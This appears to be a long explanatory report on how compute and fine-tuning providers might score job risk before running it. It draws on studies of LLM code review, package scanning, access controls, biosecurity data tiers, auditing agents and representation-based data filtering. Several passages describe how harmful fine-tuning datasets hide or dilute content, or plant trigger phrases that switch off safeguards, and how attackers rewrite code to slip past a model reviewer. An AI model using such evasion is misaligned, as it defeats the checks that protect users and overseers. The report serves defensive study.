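A training script defines how to adjust a model's weights, the parameters that determine its behavior. The starting weights usually come from a file that somebody else made, and the data come from a folder. The same script can therefore produce either a help-desk assistant or a model built for fraud. Even a reader who understood the script perfectly couldn't tell which without the starting weights and data. This limit is unrelated to Rice's theorem, which concerns what an algorithm can determine about a program's behavior.

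Inference code has the same gap. A script that loads a model and answers questions looks the same whichever model it loads, so the reader has to know what is in the weights file.

*Machine Learning for Toxicity Prediction Using Chemical Structures* describes a type of network that learns to produce molecules resembling a set of real ones. Developers can steer it towards a property such as low toxicity by choosing example molecules with that property, without changing the training method. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* warns that a single biological model can be used for medicine or misused. As its title indicates, *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* looks for a safeguard in the data.

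Reading the training data would help, although its effects can surprise even the people who chose it. Code can also contain clues, such as a comment, a revealing file name or a set of test questions. The most informative clue is often the objective, the quantity that the program maximizes or minimizes. In ordinary fine-tuning of a language model, nearly everyone uses the same objective, which is to predict the next token. But in reinforcement learning, and in programs that search for a good design, a programmer often writes a scoring rule for the task, and this rule may show the purpose, at least to someone who knows the subject.

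### The drug-discovery case

The best-known example of a harmful purpose in a scoring rule comes from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company in North Carolina that looks for treatments for rare diseases. Its software, MegaSyn, generates possible drug molecules and scores them, normally giving lower scores to those it predicts to be toxic. To prepare for an invited talk at a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons, the company's Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins reversed this part of the score so that predicted toxicity earned a molecule a higher score.

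According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the software produced 40,000 molecules in less than six hours on a 2015 Mac, including known chemical weapons and new molecules it predicted to be toxic. Urbina, Ekins and two colleagues published a commentary on the experiment in 2022 and withheld the details.

Nobody made or tested any of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, concludes that the experiment proved how easily someone can redirect such software, but not that the molecules were toxic. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that what seems possible in theory has often proved impossible in practice. Her objection concerns how much harm would follow. The case matters for a provider that reads code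 because the purpose changed completely with hardly any change to the program.

In Radiolab's *40,000 Recipes for Murder* (2022), Urbina describes the edit as a couple of copy-and-paste changes and a few typed characters. If an unknown customer had sent the altered program to a provider, someone reading the code would have seen software that proposes molecules, predicts their properties and combines the predictions into a score. To notice anything odd, the reader would have had to know which number represented toxicity, whether higher values meant more or less toxic, and that drug developers normally want less toxicity.

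A programmer without a background in drug research could easily have missed it, especially if the variables had uninformative names. A specialist would have had a much better chance of spotting it, but might still have found an innocent explanation, because researchers can have good reasons to generate molecules predicted to be toxic, such as testing whether another program recognises them. The subject matter would not have stood out either, because the company had already used MegaSyn for legitimate work on closely related molecules. Urbina told Scientific American that the run "wasn't any different from something we had done before".

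The edit would have been much easier to find by comparing the script with the original program, since ordinary software tools highlight every changed line. A provider could do that only if the same customer had submitted an earlier version or the original was public. If the direction of the score had been set in a separate settings file, the script would not have changed at all.

The job's size would not have helped in scoring its risk. If the Mac performed a trillion operations per second, which is plausible for a computer of its age, six hours would come to about 2 × 10^16 FLOP, less than a hundredth of what the customer-support job needs. Anyone repeating the experiment could also use their own computer, in which case no compute provider would receive the job.

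### Language models as code readers

Someone with the right background could have spotted the reversed score, and large language models are trained on a great deal of both chemistry and code. A provider could use one to check every script, which would cost far less than hiring specialists. The closest measured evidence comes from studies of malicious software packages, which attackers upload to public collections hoping developers will install them.

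These results apply only partly to compute jobs. A malicious package does its harm through its own code, for example by copying passwords to an attacker's server, so a reviewer can find the evidence by reading the code. The same skill would help a provider recognise a job that attacks its computers, but it would help much less with a job whose code is ordinary and whose finished model is harmful.

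Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, asked 13 models whether files from Python packages were malicious. They tried five wordings of the request and up to three randomness settings. They scored each combination with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only when both precision and the detection rate are high. The models' average scores across these combinations ranged from 0.40 to 0.99.

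The models rarely missed malicious files but often flagged safe ones. The detection rate fell below half in only 1.6% of the combinations. Precision fell below half in 51% of them, meaning that most of the files flagged in those combinations were harmless.

Small changes in the set-up had large effects. The average F1 was 0.74 with a plain request but 0.23 when the request included a few worked examples, not far above the score from flagging every file. One model scored 0 or 1 on the same files with the same wording, depending only on the randomness setting. A provider could rely on a model's published score only if the provider copied the exact set-up.

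OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did best, making no mistakes in eight of its ten combinations, but the test for this task used only 10 malicious files and 93 safe ones. Even a perfect result on so few files is statistically compatible with a true detection rate of about 74% and a true false-positive rate of about 3%. Ryan and colleagues estimate that the real collection has about 73 safe packages for every malicious one. At that ratio and a 3% false-positive rate, fewer than one in three flagged packages would be malicious, even if the model caught every malicious package.

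The samples were also easier to read than most real software. To match the malicious packages, which are usually tiny, Ryan and colleagues kept only the shortest safe packages of at least 20 lines. The longest of these had 260 lines, while the median in the collection they came from was 288. A training script may be short, but it calls libraries with many thousands of lines. The packages were public, so the models may have been trained on some of them.

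In a further test, the models had to explain why 370 packages were malicious, using a list of 47 warning signs. On average they identified 41% of the signs that were present, and they reported many that were not. Ryan and colleagues conclude that the models were matching familiar patterns without following what the program did. For instance, the models often reported an attack when they saw a command to download a file, even when the download was safe. Training scripts routinely download models, write large files and start other programs, so they would probably set off the same false alarms.

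The models missed most of the signs that depended on context or intent, including 88% of the cases in which a package used harmless-looking features as a disguise. Ryan and colleagues explain that the models cannot distinguish a legitimate feature from a malicious one when the code does what its documentation describes. Some of the errors were in the answer key, however. For one package, the key listed an attack that the programmer had disabled, while the model correctly identified a different command that was active.

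Language models seem to do better on narrower questions. *MalTotal* (2026) describes a detection system that uses a language model to label functions from software libraries as sensitive or not, based on what each function does. The researchers checked 347 of the 694 functions that the model had labelled sensitive and found four mistakes, or about 1%. They did not check for sensitive functions that the model had missed. In case the model had memorised known attacks, they also tested the system on 260 malicious packages released after January 2025, and report that it still performed strongly. A provider could use a model this way to list what a script can do, and leave someone else to judge its purpose.

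Another way to test whether a model understands code is to ask it whether two programs always give the same result, since familiar keywords are little help with that. *EquiBench* (2025) tests 17 models this way on 2,400 pairs of programs. Cohen proved that no procedure can always answer this question, but a model that usually answered it correctly could help a provider recognise a forbidden program that someone had rewritten. It could also help confirm that a customer's script was equivalent to an approved one, although equivalent scripts can still train on different data.

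### How far a better reader could get

All of these results may understate what the strongest current models can do, and the false-alarm rates may not be permanent. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and most of the other models that Ryan and colleagues tested are small enough to run on a single large GPU. Rice's theorem may not be a practical obstacle for the newest models either. It applies to language models because they are programs, but it guarantees only that a model will be wrong about some programs. A provider would not need to care if those were strange constructions that no customer submits.

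Attackers are a greater concern for the provider because they choose what code to submit. An attacker with access to the provider's model could rewrite a script until the model no longer flagged it, and with an open model could do so unnoticed. They could also add misleading comments to the code. Ryan and colleagues tested existing packages, none of them rewritten to get past a particular model, so detection rates may be lower against a determined attacker.

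Better models may well become harder to fool. They still can't recover information that isn't in the script. Consider again a provider with 1,000 jobs, of which 20 are harmful, and suppose that the scripts fall into three groups. (The numbers are invented.)

| Type of script | Harmful jobs | Harmless jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts whose code gives away a harmful purpose | 5 | 0 |
| One standard fine-tuning script, identical in every job | 15 | 500 |
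| All other scripts | 0 | 480 |
| Total | 20 | 980 |

A perfect reader would flag the five revealing scripts and raise no false alarms, for a detection rate of 25%. The other 15 harmful jobs use exactly the same standard script as 500 harmless ones, so even a perfect reader must give all 515 the same score. To catch any of the 15, the provider would have to flag all 515. This would raise the detection rate to 100%, but it would also raise the false-positive rate to 51% and reduce precision to about 4%.

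The usefulness of reading code therefore depends on what share of harmful jobs use distinctive code, and nobody has measured this for general compute jobs. The share is probably higher for jobs that attack other computers or search for designs with an explicit scoring rule. It is probably lower for fine-tuning, where customers with different aims can use the same public script. A provider needs evidence from outside the script, such as the training examples, to separate the 15 from the 500.

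## What software packages and access requests reveal

The 15 harmful jobs in that example share their script with 500 harmless ones, but a provider may also have each job's dependency list and access requests. Harmful and harmless jobs use the same tools, so the dependency list mostly helps to identify the kind of work. An access request can reveal more, because a job may request access that its stated purpose doesn't require.

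### What a dependency list can suggest

For the customer-support job, the list might have five entries. PyTorch does the training, `transformers` loads the language model, `datasets` reads the examples, `peft` trains a small set of new parameters while the original ones stay frozen, and `accelerate` divides the work among several chips. A reviewer could guess from this that the customer wants to fine-tune a language model on more than one chip, but none of the packages is specific to customer support.

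Some package lists reveal more than others about a job's subject. RDKit, a package for handling chemical structures, suggests chemistry, and Biopython suggests biology. A package's absence is weaker evidence than its presence. A job can train one model across many chips, known as distributed training, without a specialised package, because PyTorch includes its own routines for this. A customer can also copy a package's code into the script and leave the package off the list.

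The customer's package list may not determine which software runs. If an entry has no version number, the installer picks a version, usually the newest. Most packages also need others that the customer doesn't list, so five entries can easily lead to dozens of installed packages. A provider that wants to know exactly what will run can ask for a lock file, which gives the version of every package, including the indirect ones.

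If the provider knows the exact package versions, it can check for packages that have known security flaws or have been reported as malicious. Attackers often give a malicious package a name that programmers could type by mistake. *SIREN* (Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer trick, in which attackers publish malicious packages under names that language models invent when they write code. Programmers who trust the model then install them. If a provider found such a package in the customer-support job, the customer would more likely be the victim than the attacker, so the provider should warn the customer first.

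Ordinary packages are poor evidence of a customer's intent. When Urbina and Ekins reversed the toxicity score in their drug-discovery software, they changed a few characters and had no obvious reason to change any packages. A standard fine-tuning script needs the same packages whether it trains a help-desk assistant or a fraud model, so a reviewer can't use the package list to separate the 15 jobs from the 500.

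### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a program's components. It can include their versions, suppliers and hashes. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one character in the file changes the hash. An AI bill of materials also lists the datasets, the starting model and the training settings.

A bill of materials that a developer writes by hand is only another declaration. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype training platform that writes the bill itself. The customer uploads a model, a dataset and settings, and the platform runs the training in an isolated environment. It records the inputs, settings, software environment and outputs, hashes the files, and signs the bill with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the platform produced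 the bill and that nobody has altered the files since.

In tests, producing the bill took about 0.4 seconds, whether training took 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. But the platform accepts no custom code, because a customer who could run any program might falsify the record. So far it only trains models that sort items into categories or predict numbers from tables or images, so it couldn't run the customer-support job.

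The signature shows which files went into the training, but not whether they are safe. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that the platform doesn't check the quality of the data or the intent behind it, so a deliberately corrupted dataset would pass if its format was valid. A fraud ring's 50,000 examples would pass too. The starting model also needs checking, since some model files can contain code that runs when a program loads them. The platform has a safe loading mode to prevent this, but its designers warn that someone might bypass it.

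The complete bill also comes too late for a pre-run score, because it includes the finished model. A provider could still hash the starting model and the dataset at submission and compare the results with the hashes of files known to be harmful. A match would be strong evidence, but the absence of one would mean little because the customer could avoid a match by changing one character in one example.

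### Recognising programs on research computers

Most of the measured evidence on identifying software comes from supercomputer centres, which want to know what their users run so that they can plan purchases, solve problems and catch misuse. *Standing Together for Reproducibility in Large-Scale Computing* (2014) describes XALT, a tool that automatically records the compilers, libraries (collections of code that other programs can use) and versions behind users' jobs. The records can have large gaps. According to *Workload Analysis of Blue Waters* (2017), a study of an American supercomputer, XALT data covered jobs that used only 4% of the computing time after late 2015. An earlier tool had complete data for 51% of the computing time in 2014 and 2015, and partial data for another 31%.

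Jakobsche and Robertsén's team tested a successor, SIREN, on LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland. SIREN records the libraries that a program loads and, for Python jobs, the packages that the script imports. Twelve volunteers ran 13,448 jobs with it between December 2024 and March 2025. The libraries often indicated the scientific field. One program's name and location gave no clue to its purpose, but it matched a known copy of ICON, a climate model, on every feature compared. Its libraries included several common in climate software, which supported the match.

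SIREN collects its data as each program starts, so a provider could use it to stop a job within moments but not to score it in advance. It also misses programs that run inside containers, which are sealed software packages that AI developers use widely. The volunteers knew about the monitoring and had no reason to hide anything, so the test doesn't show how well SIREN would work against someone who did.

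A provider can analyse a compiled program before it starts. Jakobsche and Ciorba (2024) did this in *Using Malware Detection Techniques for HPC Application Classification* with fuzzy hashes, which, unlike ordinary hashes, stay similar when files are similar. The software splits a file into chunks based on the file's content, hashes each chunk and joins the results. Comparing two fuzzy hashes gives a similarity score from 0 to 100. For example, the function names in two versions of OpenMalaria, a program that simulates the spread of malaria, scored 79.

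Jakobsche and Ciorba collected 5,333 program files from 92 scientific applications at the University of Basel and trained a classifier to recognise which application a file came from. It achieved an average F1 score of 0.90. They also included 852 files from 19 applications the classifier had never seen. It correctly labelled 75% of these "unknown", and 92% of the files it labelled "unknown" came from those applications.

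The reported figures imply that the classifier wrongly labelled about 3% of familiar files as unknown. Nearly a third of the test files were unfamiliar. If only one in 100 were, only about one in five "unknown" labels would be correct at the same error rates. Some of the errors came from inconsistent program names in the dataset. The program Augustus appeared under two spellings, one in the familiar group and one in the unfamiliar group, so some correct identifications of it counted as errors.

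These results carry over poorly to AI jobs. The test included no malicious software, and the method can't distinguish between Python scripts, the usual form of AI training code. Function names accounted for 79% of the weight in the classifier's decisions, so the method also fails if someone removes them from a compiled program, which is a common way to save space or hide what a program does.

### Detecting cryptocurrency mining

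Cryptocurrency mining is one of the few kinds of misuse that researchers have tried to detect directly. Miners earn digital currency by running huge numbers of calculations, and they can avoid most of the cost by using someone else's computers. insideHPC (2021) reports that Idaho National Laboratory developed what it called a proof-of-concept test, which checks a compiled program for mining code when a user submits it.

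Los Alamos National Laboratory also built a detector that examines code. India TV reports that the lab's researchers tested it by comparing a known harmless program with a Bitcoin miner, and that it identified the miner faster and more reliably than conventional analysis. That test doesn't measure how often the detector would flag the many other harmless programs on a supercomputer.

The stronger results come from watching jobs as they run. In *Taxonomist*, Ates, Tuncer and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on 721 measurements a second from each machine, including memory use and network traffic. Their data included more than 50,000 ordinary jobs, several miners and a password cracker, and they report an F-score above 95%. But the classifier identified a program only after it had finished. *Misuse*, a set of notes from the German university RWTH Aachen, suggests counting processor instructions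 that miners use heavily and other programs rarely need, but warns that some legitimate software uses them too.

Cryptocurrency mining is a relatively easy target because the computation is itself the misuse. If a centre forbids mining and recognises a mining program, it has found a violation. Recognising a fine-tuning program doesn't by itself show misuse, because nearly everyone who runs one is allowed to.

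### The false alarms that a registry would accept

Package registries, like compute providers, receive many submissions, but only a few are harmful. The Python Package Index (PyPI) is the main public collection of Python packages. In *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches*, Vu, Newman and Meyers (2022) interviewed two people from PyPI's maintainer community and an academic researcher about automatic malware scanning.

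The interviewees said an administrator would spend about 20 minutes a week on reports of malware. PyPI was then receiving about 20,000 new releases a week, and its administrators were removing about 20 malicious packages a week. If each malicious package takes a minute to check, no time is left for false alarms.

Vu and colleagues then tested three scanners on 168 malicious packages, 1,430 popular packages and 986 random ones. The scanners flagged between 15% and 97% of harmless packages, depending on the scanner, the files it read and the group of packages. At 15%, 20,000 releases a week would produce about 3,000 false alarms, or 50 hours of work. The scanner with that rate caught 59% of the malicious packages, so administrators would find about 12 of the week's 20 malicious releases mixed in with the 3,000 false alarms.

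The administrators considered even a false-positive rate of 0.01%, or about two false alarms a week, too high. Vu and colleagues put the limit at 0.001%, or one false alarm every five weeks, for a scanner that checks packages after publication. For a scanner that holds each package back until it passes, they wanted an even lower rate, an answer within seconds and a way to appeal. A pre-run risk score that can stop jobs is this second kind of check.

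A compute provider could probably accept more false alarms than PyPI, which relies on a handful of volunteers. The provider has paying customers and can hire reviewers, and a large job may justify several hours of review. But PyPI gets help from security companies, which scan its packages for publicity, sort through the false alarms themselves and report what they find. A provider lacks this help because its customers' jobs, unlike PyPI's packages, are private.

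Newer scanners are better, but may still fall far short of what the administrators wanted. The test by Ryan and colleagues was small, so even for the best language model it could not rule out a false-positive rate of about 3%, 300 times the rate PyPI's administrators had already rejected. Scanners of this kind would also miss a customer who uses safe packages to train a harmful model.

### Permissions before the run and access during it

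Access requests have a practical advantage over code and package lists, because providers such as AWS don't count permissions as protected customer content. A job's requests can cover four things:

- Data permissions determine which folders or databases the job can read.
- Write permissions determine where it can save, change or delete files.
- Network permissions determine which outside addresses it can contact.
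- Credentials let the job use other services in the customer's name.

Credentials are the hardest to assess. A provider may know that a job carries a token for another company's service, but not whether the token lets it read one file or delete everything.

A permission limits what a job can reach but doesn't show what the job will do within that limit. A job that can read a folder and contact any network address might read each file once, or it might copy the whole folder to an unknown server. The provider can tell which only by monitoring the job.

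*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) lists access patterns that could be warning signs in biological databases, such as a sudden surge in downloads, an unusual combination of datasets, or a user connecting from an unexpected country. Software can detect these patterns without reading the data, but it needs a good record of normal activity to compare them with. That record is often missing, and a customer's first job has no earlier activity to compare it with.

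Providers can sometimes use permissions to prevent behavior they would otherwise have to detect. For instance, they can limit how much data a job may download in an hour, or allow it to contact only the address that holds its starting model. If the limit holds, the provider doesn't have to predict whether the customer would have exceeded it. But network limits don't prevent every kind of misuse. Ates and colleagues point out that a firewall can stop cryptocurrency miners from getting the latest records they need, but a password cracker can work without an internet connection.

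### Data that comes with an approved use

For most datasets, a permission shows only that someone allowed the job to read the files. Controlled datasets also have a record of why access was granted. The best-known example is dbGaP, a database run by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that links people's genetic data with their health and other traits. A researcher applies for particular datasets and describes the planned research. An NIH committee then checks whether the plan fits each dataset's limits, which reflect what the participants agreed to. For example, some participants may have allowed any health research, and others only research on one disease.

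Such an approval would give a compute provider much better evidence than a three-word statement of purpose. The provider could check that the person submitting the job is named in the approval, that the job reads only the approved datasets and that the declared purpose matches the approved one. The approval still wouldn't prove that the code does the approved research.

Bloomfield and colleagues report that approval by NIH committees can take months, that scientists have complained of arbitrary or obscure decisions, and that appealing is difficult or impossible. Requiring such approval before a job runs would add those delays to the job.

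NIH's controls mainly protect privacy. Bloomfield and colleagues propose similar controls for data that could help an AI model design dangerous viruses. According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), they are concerned about models trained on DNA, with designs similar to those of language models, rather than ordinary chatbots. Their proposal sorts data on disease-causing organisms and viruses into five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on what a model could learn from the data.

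| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which includes the vast majority of biological data | None, with optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs, risk scoring and a record of stated intent |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals spread between species, survive or escape detection | Accredited identity |
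| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of the specific use |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than the natural forms | Screening in advance |

Some early evidence suggests that access to such data affects what a model can do. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out viruses that infect complex organisms, and the model did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. When several of the people who wrote the proposal fine-tuned it on human viruses, its predictions about them improved. A fine-tuning job can use far too little computation to attract attention, so a request for the data may be the clearest warning a provider gets.

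The proposal also includes software that would score a job's risk before it accesses controlled data. The score would depend on factors such as how closely the job's genetic sequences resemble controlled ones, where the data came from and how trusted the user is. A high score would stop the job or send it to a human reviewer, as already happens with orders for synthetic DNA. Bloomfield and colleagues have not tested such a score, and they warn that it would need a low false-positive rate to avoid blocking legitimate work.

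For the two highest levels, they recommend trusted research environments, in which researchers bring their code to the data and can take out only results that have passed a check. The operator controls which packages a job installs and whether the job can reach the internet, and can forbid researchers from taking out a model trained on hazardous data. Health researchers in England use one such system, OpenSAFELY, to study patient records. These examples don't involve training large AI models, which would need much more computing power.

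One objection is that the controls could slow urgent research. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), an essay from the University of Virginia, suggests that the framework might have restricted much of the early research data on the virus. The framework would lift restrictions on data about pathogens behind a major outbreak, so any delay would depend on how quickly officials lifted them.

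The levels may also be too narrow, because they apply only to newly created data and would leave existing public data open. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that dangerous abilities require data on what viruses do as well as their genetic sequences, but acknowledge that several models already predict how well viruses will thrive from sequences alone. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, says it is unresolved how broad such controls must be to stop malicious users.

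### Requests that go beyond the job's need

A signal is useful for scoring only if it is more common among harmful jobs than among harmless ones. PyTorch isn't a useful signal in fine-tuning jobs, since nearly every customer uses it. A request for access that the job doesn't need is more likely to be useful, because an honest customer has less reason to make it.

The clearest evidence for this comes from the PyPI tests. Python packages can include an installation script, which mainly puts files in the right place. Vu and colleagues applied PyPI's own malware rules first to these scripts alone, then to every Python file in each package.

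| Files checked | Malicious packages flagged | Random packages flagged | Popular packages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation script only | 58.9% | 14.9% | 33.2% |
| All Python files | 85.7% | 67.8% | 94.2% |

The rules flagged malicious packages about four times as often as random ones when applied to installation scripts. When applied to all files, the same rules flagged malicious packages only about 1.3 times as often as random ones, and flagged popular packages more often than malicious ones. Contacting a server or starting another program is normal in most software, so it reveals little about whether a package is malicious, but an installation script seldom needs to do either.

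The type of action mattered too. Network connections in the installation script were most common among malicious packages, while starting another program was about equally common in all three groups. A provider would therefore have to measure which unusual permissions harmful jobs request more often than harmless ones, rather than treat them all as warning signs. Nobody appears to have published such a measurement for compute jobs.

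Research centres similarly ask whether a program fits the project that received the computing time. A molecular simulation is unremarkable in a chemistry project but strange in a climate project. Jakobsche and Ciorba suggest comparing each program with what the user, the user's group or the project normally runs, and note that a sudden change may mean that someone has stolen the user's password. Research centres often have a project description to check the program against, while a commercial provider may have only a short phrase such as "for customer support".

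Customers also request more access than they need for innocent reasons. Working out the minimum permissions takes time, so a hurried programmer may ask for access to every folder in the company's account. If many honest customers do this, a score that penalises excess requests will mostly flag carelessness. A provider can reduce the problem by offering narrow default permissions for each type of job and asking for a reason only when a customer wants more.

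A dishonest customer can also invent a broader purpose to match the request. For example, someone who wants controlled virus data could describe the job as vaccine research. This works less well when a committee must approve access to the data, because the customer would have to convince the committee as well as the provider.

### The access that the customer-support job needs

The customer-support job needs to read one folder, get one public model and save one finished model. The table compares these requests with some that would exceed what the job needs.

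| Request | Does the job need it? | A sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Read the folder with the 50,000 examples | Yes | Allow |
| Download the 8-billion-parameter model | Yes, once | Allow that address only, or supply a copy |
| Save files to one results folder | Yes | Allow |
| Contact any internet address throughout the run | Probably not | Ask why, or block it after the download |
| Read every folder in the company's account | No | Offer access to the one folder |
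| Delete files outside the results folder | No | Refuse the permission and run the job |
| Read BDL-3 virus data | No | Send the job to a reviewer |

In most of these cases, the provider can remove the excess permission without refusing the job. An honest customer would probably accept the narrower access or explain why the job needs more. For example, a customer may want the job to send progress reports to its own monitoring service, and the provider can allow that one address. If a customer insists on unrestricted access without giving a reason, that is stronger evidence of risk than the original request.

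The request for virus data is different because no plausible help-desk assistant needs it. The request might be a mistake, such as a settings file copied from another project, but a reviewer should find out before the job starts. By contrast, Biopython in the package list would justify a question at most, since the company might sell laboratory equipment.

These checks would help most against jobs that steal data, attack other computers or seek controlled material. They would do little against the fraud ring, because it would need the same five packages and three permissions as the honest company.

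## Predicting a model's behaviour from its training data

The honest company and the fraud ring would probably differ in their training examples. A provider that rents out bare machines doesn't normally read those examples, but a fine-tuning service such as OpenAI's receives them as part of the order, trains one of its own models on them, and hosts the result. The customer submits no code, so checking the dataset covers most of what is uncertain about the job.

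These services are the closest existing example of risk scoring for individual jobs. They keep the finished model, so they can test it before the customer uses it. A general compute provider usually cannot, because a customer who rents machines can download the model and leave.

### What fine-tuning services check

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, list the checks that providers use, citing 2025 documentation from OpenAI and Microsoft. The only one that works before training is filtering the uploaded examples for harmful content. The others are testing the finished model and moderating its answers once people are using it.

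A content filter checks each example separately and flags text on subjects such as violence. Egler and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation software on eight datasets that make a model harmful, and it flagged nothing in most of them. One dataset mixed a few harmful examples into a public collection of ordinary training conversations. The filter flagged some of the ordinary examples, including a philosophical passage about death, but none of the harmful ones.

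The researchers deliberately chose datasets that get past existing checks, so this test is weak evidence of how the filter handles a careless customer. The filter may well flag a fraud ring that uploads openly criminal text. It fails when each example looks harmless and the harm comes from the dataset as a whole.

### An agent that audits fine-tuning jobs

Egler and colleagues built an auditing agent, a language model that can use software tools over many steps, to look at whole jobs. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from the AI company Anthropic. It investigated each job and gave it a risk score from 0 to 10.

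The test set had eight harmful and five benign fine-tunes of OpenAI's GPT models. Some of the harmful datasets hid their content or diluted it with ordinary text, and others taught the model to drop its safeguards only in particular circumstances. The benign datasets were two general collections of instructions and answers, a set of questions about proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for teaching.

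The agent audited each fine-tune 20 times with each set of tools, which gave 160 audits of harmful jobs and 100 of benign ones per set. The table shows the detection rate at three false-positive rates. The last column, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful job scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| What the agent could do | Needs the trained model? | 0% false positives | 1% | 5% | AUROC |
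|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| View training examples | No | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Question the model before and after training | Yes | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Run a standard safety test | Yes | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| View examples and question the models | Yes | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| The same, plus a safety test adapted to the data | Yes | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
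| The same, plus summaries of the whole dataset | Yes | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| All tools, including writing and running code | Yes | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

Only the first row describes a score that a provider could compute before the run. At a 1% false-positive rate, the agent detected 37 of the 160 harmful cases (23.1%) by viewing examples, compared with 90 when it had every tool. Summarising the dataset also needs no trained model, so a pre-run score could use both viewing and summaries. That score might detect more than 23.1% of harmful cases, but the researchers tested summaries only alongside questions to the model.

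Access to the trained model helps because the agent can test its guesses. For example, if it sees signs in the data that a certain phrase switches off the safeguards, it can try that phrase on the model before and after training. Questioning the models without seeing the data was nearly useless because the agent did not know what to ask.

However, viewing the data alone gave a slightly higher AUROC than using the full set of tools. The agent could rank jobs about as well from the data alone, but it could not set a threshold that caught many harmful jobs and almost no benign ones. A data-only score would therefore be more useful to a provider for choosing which jobs a person should review than for refusing jobs automatically.

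### How firm the 1% is

With 100 benign audits, a 1% false-positive rate means one false alarm. The agent with all tools detected 56.2% of harmful cases when the researchers allowed one false alarm, but only 6.2% when they allowed none. Without the coding tool, the agent's detection rate rose from 4.2% with one false alarm allowed to 59.5% with five. Such large differences between neighbouring thresholds suggest that repeating the experiment could produce quite different figures.

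One false alarm in 100 audits would be compatible with a true rate of about 5% even if the audits were independent. They were not, because the agent audited the same five jobs 20 times each. If a sixth benign job had triggered a false alarm in all 20 of its audits, the false-positive rate would have been 21 in 120, or about 18%. The researchers also chose the threshold using the same audits they report, which tends to make results look better than they would on new jobs.

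The agent also gave high scores to some benign jobs, though some of these scores may not be errors. It scored the protein dataset highly because it mistook the contents for false medical information. But the model trained on Kashmiri text sometimes answered harmful requests that it should have refused, though not very usefully. Egler and colleagues consider some of these high scores justified. The customer's intent was innocent but the model still became less safe, so whether the score was wrong depends on whether the provider wants to predict the customer's intent or the model's safety.

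Repeating the audit seems to help. In another test, ten agents audited each job by viewing data and questioning the models, and an eleventh reviewed their work and investigated further. Together they detected 49.4% of harmful cases with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools.

A single audit cost about $1, while the average fine-tune in the study cost $120. The customer-support job needs about 2.5 chip-hours, which would cost about $8 at an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour. One audit would add an eighth to that price, and a team of eleven would cost more than the job. Because the job is so cheap, the provider could instead run the 19 minutes of training and hold the model until an agent has questioned it. That would no longer be a pre-run score, and a customer on rented machines would have to agree to it, but the evidence would be much better.

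### Scoring examples from a model's internal representations

An auditing agent judges a dataset by reading it. Another approach is to feed each example to a language model and examine the numbers it computes internally. Each layer of the model turns text into a long list of numbers, called a representation, which can be treated as an arrow. Texts that the model processes in similar ways produce arrows that point in similar directions.

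Persona vectors, which researchers introduced in 2025, are directions in a model's representations that correspond to character traits, such as flattery. To compute one, researchers take the average representation when the model shows the trait and subtract the average when it doesn't. A training example scores higher the further its representation points along the vector, and training on a dataset full of high-scoring examples would probably strengthen the trait.

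*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives some evidence that these directions are stable. Vectors that researchers extracted early in a model's initial training could still steer the finished model's behaviour, so a provider might be able to reuse a vector across versions of the same model. But success at steering a model doesn't establish that the vectors can screen its training data.

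Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, developed a related score for a common problem: ordinary fine-tuning data can make a model more willing to answer harmful requests. They use several directions instead of one, and average over three open models from different developers. The method has four steps:

1. Find the three layers in each model that most affect whether it refuses requests, by strengthening and weakening each layer slightly and counting how the refusals change.
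2. Feed the model 100 harmful requests, each paired once with a refusal and once with a harmful answer, and record the representations in those layers.
3. Find the 16 main directions among the refusals (the safe directions) and the 16 main directions among the harmful answers (the unsafe directions).
4. Measure how much of a training example's representation lies along each set.

If h is the example's representation, u is the part of h that lies along the unsafe directions, and s is the part along the safe ones, the score is:

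risk = (|u|² − |s|²) / |h|²

The bars denote the length of an arrow. If the unsafe directions account for 30% of the squared length and the safe ones for 10%, the example scores 0.2. Scores run from −1 to 1, and the final score is the average over the three models.

Wu and colleagues scored two public instruction datasets, removed the riskiest 20% of examples from each, and trained four other models on the rest. They then sent the models harmful requests from two standard tests. Averaged over all the combinations, models trained on the full datasets complied with 48% of the requests, and models trained on the filtered ones with 15%. Removing a random 20% reduced the figure only to 42%, so the score was selecting examples that made the models more likely to comply. Filtering by score barely changed the models' general usefulness.

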